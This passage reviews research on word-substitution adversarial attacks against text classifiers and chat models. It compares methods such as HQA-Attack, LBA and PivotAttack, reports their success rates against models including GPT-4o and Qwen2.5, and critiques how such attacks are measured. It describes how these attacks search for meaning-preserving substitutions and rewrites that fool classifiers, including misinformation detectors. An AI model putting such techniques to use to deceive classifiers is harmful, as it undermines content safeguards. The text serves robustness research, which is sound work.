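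TextHoaxer beat HQA-Attack on all four datasets in this table, although Liu and colleagues found HQA-Attack ahead at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. HQA-Attack can use many queries on restoration before it starts to improve synonyms, which may explain its poor results with small budgets. That explanation fits IMDB less well, because HQA-Attack still trailed TextHoaxer there with 1,000 queries. The ranking of the older attacks seems to depend on the setup, which differed between the two papers.

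Guo and colleagues also tested the two parts of LBA's target on MR. Similarity was 0.835 with Q alone, 0.828 with A alone and 0.848 with both. Remembering useful positions therefore helps a little, even though the theory behind it doesn't hold. They report using the middle budget of 100 queries for this test, but the full attack's figures are identical to its results with 50 queries.

### Starting from the original text

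An attack that begins with many random replacements must use queries to undo them. *PivotAttack*, from March 2026, starts from the original sentence and makes changes from there. It first looks for a pivot set, a small group of words for which the label rarely changes if the attack keeps them and masks other words at random. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the pivot set was "great" and "character". The attack then replaces the pivot words with synonyms, choosing those that keep the sentence most similar to the original.

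The search for the pivot set is a multi-armed bandit problem, which means finding the best of several options in a limited number of trials. Here the options are the words that could join the set, and each trial is a query. With a limit of 100 queries, the attack can use up to 80 on this search.

The bandit algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rate at which the chosen set keeps the label in place is at most ε below that of the best set. The *PivotAttack* paper calls this formulation rigorous, but it sets ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85. These values leave almost no guarantee, only at least a 15% chance that the shortfall is at most 90 percentage points.

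Experiments give some support to the idea of pivot words. Using random words instead of the pivot set lowered the success rate against WordLSTM from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR. Most of the successes therefore didn't depend on finding the pivot words.

Working outward tends to find examples with few changes, because the attack starts with none. But PivotAttack has no later stage that improves the synonyms once the label has changed, so it may stop well short of the optimum. It also stops early on texts whose label rarely changes under random masking, which saves queries but may miss some adversarial examples.

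### How to read the result tables

Attacks that share a random start usually have the same success rate, because every method has an adversarial example if the start changes the label and fails if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues therefore give one accuracy figure for all four attacks on each victim. The success rate measures how easily random synonyms change the victim's label, and the similarity measures how well each search improves the result.

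Papers average the similarity over successful attacks only, so an attack can get a high average by succeeding only on easy texts. Suppose the optima for four texts have similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86. An attack that finds all four is better than one that finds only the first, but its average is 0.92 instead of 0.97.

With 100 queries per AG's News item, TextFooler reached a mean similarity of 0.957 against BERT, compared with 0.850 for LBA, but it succeeded on only 16% of the items, compared with LBA's 78%. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude attacks with much lower success rates from their comparison of quality. *PivotAttack* reports a similarity of 99.5% against BERT on Yelp, but this average covers only the 9.7% of attacks that succeeded.

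The same effect can hide an improvement in the victim model's robustness. After the random start, ordinary BERT labelled 2.8% of AG's News items correctly, while a version that Liu and colleagues hardened with HotFlip's adversarial training labelled 21.7% correctly. HQA-Attack's mean similarity was almost the same against both, at 73.8% and 72.7%, but this average excludes the attacks that each model resisted.

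Limits on the number of changed words also affect success rates. Guo and colleagues report that LeapAttack succeeded on 93.6% of MR reviews against BERT with 100 queries. *PivotAttack* reports a 37.6% success rate for LeapAttack with the same dataset, type of victim and query budget. LeapAttack changed 17.0% of the words on average in the first experiment and 5.0% in the second, where the base limit on changed words was 10%. Under a strict limit, many poor adversarial examples count as failures, and attacks with the same random start no longer share a success rate because only some improve their texts enough to meet the limit.

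Maheshwary and colleagues discarded examples in which more than 25% of the words had changed, which improves the averages for the rest. In their own paper, their genetic algorithm changed 10.7% of the words in MR reviews, but it changed 14.5% when Liu and colleagues limited it to 1,000 queries. The discarded examples and the tighter query limit could both have contributed to the difference.

One way to avoid most of these problems is to report the share of all attacked texts for which each method reaches a given similarity, counting failures as zero similarity. Guo and colleagues plot something close to this, but only for successful examples.

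### Results on language models

Liu and colleagues attacked T5 and DeBERTa, two larger relatives of BERT, with 1,000 queries per text. On MR, HQA-Attack reached similarities of 73.0% and 73.8%, nearly the same as against BERT. TextHoaxer came second with 65.7% and 66.6%.

Guo and colleagues tested three chat models by asking them to classify texts. The models were LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters each, and a version of GPT-4o. They call the last model "GPT-4o-mini-tts", which is the name of a text-to-speech model, so they may have named the wrong version. The table shows the results for Yelp reviews with 200 queries each, with BERT for comparison.

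| Victim | Success rate | LBA similarity | HQA-Attack similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.1% | 0.926 | 0.794 |
| Vicuna | 74.7% | 0.910 | 0.793 |
| LLaMA 2 | 63.1% | 0.879 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o version | 50.7% | 0.773 | 0.713 |

All the attacks started by substituting random synonyms, so the lower success rates show only that these substitutions changed these models' labels less often. A better way of finding the first adversarial example might succeed more often. LBA's texts were still more similar to the originals than HQA-Attack's in every case, although LBA changed 22% of the words in its successful attacks on the GPT-4o version. That many changes may damage a review enough to make a different label reasonable.

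*PivotAttack* tested smaller but newer models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Both classified texts from instructions alone, and Qwen2.5 was also tested after further training on each task. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries.

| Victim | Yelp | MR | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, instructions only | 81.7% / 39.8% | 71.5% / 62.2% | 19.6% / 88.7% |
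| Qwen2.5, instructions only | 89.0% / 16.1% | 79.7% / 44.1% | 23.7% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, further training | 98.3% / 3.9% | 97.0% / 32.1% | 64.0% / 46.2% |

The *PivotAttack* paper takes the results for models without further training as evidence that they are highly vulnerable, but the Yahoo figures are weak evidence of this. With ten topics, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and Qwen2.5 was right only 23.7% of the time. Many of its correct answers may have been lucky or close to a tie, so almost any change could reverse them.

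Further training raised Qwen2.5's accuracy and lowered the attack's success rate on all three datasets. It also left little difference between the attacks. On Yahoo, PivotAttack succeeded on 46.2% of the questions and HyGloadAttack, a 2024 method, on 45.8%. If the test set had 1,000 questions and the model answered 64% of them correctly, that gap is about three questions.

None of these papers tests a model released in 2026, and newer models have replaced LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o. The more accurate models in these experiments were often harder to attack, but that is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

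Some researchers now rewrite whole sentences instead of replacing words. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite claims and require a minimum similarity instead of maximising it. With ten queries per claim, the rewrites fooled fact-checking systems built on language models in 20% to 40% of cases, while word-level and character-level attacks succeeded in at most 3.9%. These results are not directly comparable, because the older attacks need class probabilities and had to work on a substitute model instead of the real target.

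## Whether the most similar example keeps its meaning

Researchers usually count a successful attack as proof that the classifier made a mistake. For an adversarial example x' of an original text x, the argument is:

1. The victim labelled the original correctly, so f(x) = y = h(x).
2. The sentence similarity Sim(x, x') is high.
3. If the similarity is high, readers would give both texts the same label, so h(x') = h(x).
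4. The victim gave the altered text a different label, so f(x') ≠ f(x).
5. Therefore the victim mislabelled the altered text: f(x') ≠ h(x').

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The adversarial condition guarantees premise 4 and, if the gold label is right, premise 1. The formula does not guarantee premise 2, because the most similar adversarial example may still differ considerably from the original. On SNLI's short sentences, Liu and colleagues report a mean similarity of only 54.2% for HQA-Attack.

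Premise 3 is false as a universal claim, because the encoder gave a cosine similarity of 0.93 to a sentence about men sitting down and one about women standing. In a weaker version, readers usually give the changed text its original label when the similarity is high. The argument then shows only that most adversarial examples expose errors, and experiments are needed to measure how many do. Those experiments must test texts that changed the victim classifier's prediction, because a change in meaning is one reason a prediction changes.

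### Readers' labels for high-similarity attacks

Liu and colleagues used four attacks on BERT to alter 50 film reviews from MR and 50 from IMDB, and asked ten volunteers to label the results. Guo and colleagues ran a test of the same size in 2026 and added their own attack, LBA. They also had GPT-4o label examples made with smaller query budgets. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the gold label.

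| Attack | MR: Liu's volunteers | MR: Guo's volunteers | MR: GPT-4o | IMDB: Liu's volunteers | IMDB: Guo's volunteers | IMDB: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 82.6 | 62.8 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| TextHoaxer | 84.8 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| LeapAttack | 84.0 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| HQA-Attack | 87.4 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
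| LBA | – | 70.4 | 66.2 | – | 90.6 | 91.9 |

HQA-Attack's figure on MR is 22 points lower in the second study. The query budget probably explains part of the gap. Guo and colleagues allowed 100 queries per MR review. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 in their main experiments but don't report the budget for the volunteers' test. With 100 queries, HQA-Attack changed 16.2% of the words in MR reviews, compared with 11.1% in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, or about three words instead of two in a 20-word review.

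But the same explanation doesn't hold for IMDB, where HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words in the first study and 14.0% in the second, yet the volunteers' figures are almost identical. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so readers may still recognise the verdict after many substitutions. The two studies also used different volunteers and BERT models.

Fifty texts are too few to rank the attacks. If each text counts as one observation, the 95% margin of error is up to about 9 points for a figure of 87.4% and 13 points for one of 65.2%. The 22-point gap between the studies is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but HQA-Attack's 2.6-point lead over TextHoaxer and LBA's 5.2-point lead over HQA-Attack could be. All the attacks in a study started from the same reviews, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but neither paper reports a significance test.

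Neither study reports how often the volunteers gave the gold label to the unaltered reviews. If that rate were 89%, then 87.4% would be a loss of less than 2 points and 65.2% a loss of about 24. There is a baseline for GPT-4o, which gave the gold label to 91.5% of the original MR reviews and 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered ones, a fall of 25 to 31 points.

With two labels, volunteers who guess will match the gold label half the time. If a share k of the altered reviews clearly keep their verdict and volunteers guess on the rest, the expected agreement with the gold label is k + (1 − k)/2, so 65.2% agreement would mean that k is only about 30%. If the other reviews clearly changed their verdict instead, k would be about 65%. An option such as "cannot tell" would distinguish these two cases.

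Similarity again predicted GPT-4o's labels poorly. On IMDB with 400 queries, mean similarity was 0.825 for the genetic algorithm and 0.844 for LeapAttack, but GPT-4o gave the gold label to 61.0% of the genetic algorithm's examples and 88.9% of LeapAttack's.

### The label and the meaning

Premise 3 assumes that texts with a high similarity score have the same meaning, and that texts with the same meaning have the same label. The second assumption usually holds, but Morris and colleagues describe an exception. If a classifier has to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

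A text can also keep its label after losing its meaning. Replacing "won" with "lost" in "The home side won the final" reverses the result, but the story still belongs under sports. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" in a film review, and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. The new phrase is nonsense, but the review still ends by calling the film "only partly satisfying", so most readers would probably keep the negative label.

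An attacker needs only h(x') = y to show that the classifier made an error. Preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement for most tasks, and some uses need it. For example, a fake news story with altered names may still count as fake news, but it no longer makes the claim its writer wanted to spread. Studies in which readers judge meaning therefore tend to report much worse results than studies in which they assign a label.

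### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on film and Yelp reviews, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on IMDB. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, showed the original and altered texts side by side, and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Both averages were well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers proposed.

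Neither attack searches for the most similar adversarial example, so the ratings do not measure how well x* preserves meaning. However, TextFooler does take its substitutes from the same kind of list as HQA-Attack.

Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT on AG's News and short Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The last two take substitutes from a masked language model. For each attack, workers rated 100 individual replacements, each shown in an 11-word excerpt, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

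| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest similarity threshold and the worst ratings. TextFooler's threshold is lower, but it also requires each new word to be close to the old one in the counter-fitted vectors. Across all 400 replacements, higher sentence similarity went with better ratings, but passing a high threshold does not guarantee that a replacement preserves the meaning. If several substitutes would change the label at the last replacement, all of these attacks except PWWS choose the one that gives the most similar text.

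Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete examples preserve meaning. They required every replacement in a text to be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of adversarial examples with i replacements, the estimate is

P(valid) = Σ p(i) q^i.

With a minimum rating of 5, the share of valid examples was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the examples do not preserve meaning, although nobody rated the complete texts.

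The formula assumes that acceptable and unacceptable replacements are spread evenly across texts. For example, if every text had five replacements and 24% of all replacements were acceptable, the formula would give 0.24^5, or about 0.08%. But if the acceptable replacements were all in the same texts, 24% of the texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues consider their estimate optimistic, partly because several changes together may alter a text more than each does alone. Clustering could make the true figure higher than the estimate, but at least 76% of the texts in this example would still be invalid.

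### Labels from larger groups of readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts altered by nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The texts were film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered and five original texts as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants later compared other altered texts with their originals and rated, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), whether the meaning was preserved.

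| Attack | Gold label given | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
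| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Participants disagreed with the gold label on 11.2% of the original texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the 28.1% disagreement on altered texts. For the first four attacks in the table, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. However, with roughly 210 judgements per attack, the study could have missed a difference of a few points.

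Kuleshov's greedy attack from 2018 has the same average meaning score as PWWS, but the share of texts to which participants gave the gold label was 12 percentage points higher for Kuleshov. Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's examples were valid by their standard, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the gold label to 85.9%. The studies used different texts and victim models, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted as valid.

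Participants were worst at identifying the correct label for texts from BAE and CLARE, doing little better than guessing, although they suspected these texts less often than those from most other attacks. Both attacks take their substitutes from masked language models, so a text can sound natural and still have the wrong sentiment.

The number of changed words did not correlate significantly with how often participants gave the gold label, but texts with more changes scored lower on meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately chose texts with a wide range of changes, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so their averages may not match what the attacks normally produce. None of the nine attacks is designed to return the adversarial example with the highest sentence similarity.

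*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million successful examples from twelve attacks on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Five workers rated each of 5,581 examples for sentiment or abuse on a scale from 1 to 5. By the median rating, 67.6% of these examples kept their label, with about 81% doing so on each of the three abuse datasets and 48% to 52% on the sentiment datasets.

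The sentiment figures partly reflect a strict counting rule. If five workers rate an altered positive review 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the median is 3, or neutral, and the label counts as lost even though no worker called the review negative. The workers also didn't rate the unaltered texts, so mild originals may have lowered the results. But some losses are clear, as when an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

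The abuse figures may be higher because an insult often survives when other words change. Some of the attacks in the collection also misspell words instead of replacing them, and a reader can easily recover "amateurish" from "aateurish". The attacks limit the changes in various ways but do not search for x*, so the 67.6% is not an estimate of how often x* keeps its label.

### Optimising an automatic score

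Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, come closer to the formula's aim. They competed in a task that asked teams to fool classifiers of misinformation, and they tried to maximise the organisers' score, called BODEGA:

BODEGA = C × BLEURT × character similarity.

Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. C is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, as in HQA-Attack's product, so among adversarial examples for the same original text, the one with the highest combined similarity gets the highest score.

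The team combined and modified several attacks, including BERT-Attack, a genetic algorithm and CLARE. Their modified BERT-Attack tried up to 72 substitutes per word instead of 36, which raised the overall score against BERT on propaganda detection from 0.43 to 0.49. The success rate rose from 69% to 80%, while the BLEURT score for meaning fell from 0.68 to 0.67. The overall score still improved because each failure counts as zero and fewer attacks failed.

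On rumour detection, the modified attack reached a character similarity of 0.96 but a BLEURT score of only 0.45. The two measures can disagree because a small change in spelling can change the meaning. For example, replacing "not" with "now" in a 100-character sentence gives a character similarity of 0.99. Lewoniewski and colleagues also developed a search that chose replacements by their effect on the victim's probabilities. If the first attempt failed, the search dropped the filter on substitutes, and its last attempt allowed punctuation marks and digits to replace words. No part of the BODEGA score depends on a reader's judgement, so a high score cannot establish premise 3.

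### Stricter thresholds

One response is to set the similarity threshold high enough that readers agree the meaning is the same. Morris and colleagues did this in TFAdjusted, their revised TextFooler. They asked people about pairs of words and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. For sentence similarity, they generated examples at thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold, and chose 0.98. They measured cosine similarity with a BERT encoder trained to compare sentences, so their 0.98 is not equivalent to 0.98 with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

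| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The ratings rose to about "agree", but success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold had the largest effect. Success on MR rose to 52.9% without it, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar check.

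Morris and colleagues found that a better search method, genetic search, recovered few of the successful attacks lost under the strict conditions. Success on MR rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432. This suggests that few MR reviews have an adversarial example that meets these conditions.

Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also discard replacements that readers accept. They tried lower ones, and corrected TextFooler so that it compared each altered text with the original instead of the previous version. That correction alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.90, the rate fell to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than published attacks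 suggest.

This conclusion depends on requiring substitutions to preserve the meaning. In Guo and colleagues' test, HQA-Attack succeeded on 93.6% of MR reviews with 100 queries, and volunteers gave the gold label to 65.2% of the sampled examples. Multiplying these figures suggests that BERT made a real labelling error on altered versions of about 61% of the reviews. If the volunteers guessed whenever the sentiment was unclear, the figure would be about 28%. Both estimates are well above TFAdjusted's 10.6%, so BERT may be fairly robust to substitutions that preserve the meaning but still make many errors on altered texts that keep their sentiment.

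In the formula itself, a minimum threshold on the same similarity score never produces a better text, because the most similar adversarial example, x*, either passes and remains the optimum or fails along with every other candidate. A word-level threshold or a check with a second encoder can change the solution, because it may exclude x* but allow a less similar candidate.

### Asking readers directly

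Researchers can also test h(x') = y without relying on similarity, because people need to label only the final example of each attack. In 2020, Morris and colleagues paid workers 6 cents per meaning rating. At that rate, ten judgements for each of 1,000 examples would cost $600 before platform fees.

Researchers should have readers label the altered text without seeing the original or the victim's prediction, and should mix in unaltered texts as a baseline. Dyrmishi and colleagues did both. Researchers also need a rule for deciding when readers agree. If ten people guess at random between two labels, at least seven will choose the gold label 17% of the time, and at least nine will do so about 1% of the time. A "cannot tell" option would identify more meaningless texts without requiring near-unanimity.

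Raters should be asked about meaning in a separate question, and its wording can affect their answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same context. The researchers then added a note with an example and stressed that the question was about meaning.

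Raters still disagree when the question is carefully worded. On average, only about five of Morris and colleagues' ten raters chose the most common of the five possible answers. An average rating of 4 can therefore include ratings from people who think the meaning changed, so researchers should report the spread of answers as well as the average.

### Language models as judges

A language model can label far more texts than a group of volunteers can. Guo and colleagues state that earlier studies found GPT-4o's evaluations to correlate well with human judgement. As a rough check, GPT-4o's figures for the five attacks and two datasets in the first table differ from their volunteers' by 1.9 points on average and 4.2 at most. LBA ranks first and the genetic algorithm last on each dataset in both sets of figures.

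But GPT-4o labelled examples made with 50 queries on MR and 400 on IMDB, while the volunteers saw examples made with 100 and 700. The comparison also uses only averages, and two judges could each give the gold label to 65 of 100 texts yet agree on only 30. To measure reliability, researchers would need to have both judges label the same altered texts and compare their answers text by text.

The attacks can also fool the language models used to check them. In the same study, the attacks changed the answer of a version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR reviews with 50 queries each. If GPT-4o gives an altered text the wrong label, the text's meaning may have changed, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as the victim. In the second case, the check rejects a valid adversarial example. If the check misses a change in meaning, it accepts an invalid one. A deterministic victim can't check its own adversarial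 examples, because it has by definition mislabelled all of them.

GPT-4o's answers also depended on the question. It gave the gold label to 94.7% of LBA's altered Yelp reviews but classified only 32.4% as fully understood. On AG's News, the figures were 87.4% and 15.5%. Guo and colleagues do not report what share of the original texts GPT-4o classified as fully understood, so the attack's effect on comprehension is unknown.

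A small set of human labels would make the model's results more useful. Let r be the share of altered texts to which the judge gives the gold label. Let a be that share among texts that kept their label according to readers, and b the share among texts that did not. The share v that kept their label is then

v = (r − b) / (a − b).

GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's MR examples (r = 0.662). If it recognised kept labels as well as it did on the unaltered reviews, a would be 0.915. The share of examples that keep their label, v, would then be 72% if GPT-4o noticed every changed label (b = 0), but 59% if it missed 30% of them (b = 0.3). People have to label some of the altered reviews to estimate b, because GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered reviews doesn't measure how often it misses a changed label.
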